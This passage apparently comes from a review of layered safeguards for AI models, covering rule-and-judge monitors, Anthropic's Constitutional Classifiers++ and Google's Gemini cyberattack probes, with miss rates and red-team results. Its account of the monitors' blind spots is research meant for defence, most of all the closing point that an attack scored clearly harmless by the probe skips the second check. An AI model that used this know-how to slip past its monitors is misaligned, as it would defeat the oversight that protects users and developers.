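where p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates. The two judges are worth about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules with one judge about 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little. The rules were more complementary, but they missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a collection of cloud-computing and software-deployment cases that they had not been designed for. An added set of rules for such cases reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth, yet caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Yang's test had no adaptive attacker, so the near-independence of rules and judges may not survive one.

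The results also depended on how Yang counted referrals to a person. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of harmful actions if a referral counted as stopping the action, but 9.8% if it did not. The lower figure is appropriate only if someone is available to review the referrals.

Two systems from large developers replace the simple veto with a different aggregation rule. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for Anthropic's Claude models. A probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's logit (55%) and the classifier's (45%). If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −4, the score is −0.7, so with a threshold of 0, the classifier's strong "harmless" score outweighs the probe's alarm.

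In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Anthropic's first published version had refused 0.38%, but a later implementation of that design refused only 0.073%, so the new aggregation rule probably accounts for little of the improvement. Human testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system over roughly 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability, but no method that produced detailed answers to all eight target questions. These results are evidence about how the safeguards fail as a whole against attackers who can adapt to them.

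Cunningham and colleagues also compared combinations of safeguards on about 7,000 stored exchanges, setting every combination to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations so that none could gain by refusing more. The probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and took less compute. The researchers chose the weights for combining scores on the same exchanges they used for testing, which may slightly exaggerate the gain.

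*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe scores each request, allowing those below a lower threshold and blocking those above an upper one. A language model decides the cases in between, which are fewer than 10% of the total. Together, the probe and the language model made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

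In both systems, a doubtful score from the probe triggers a check by a second model instead of an immediate refusal, which saves computation and avoids some false refusals. But an attack that the probe scores as clearly harmless never reaches the second model, which could have blocked it under a full veto.
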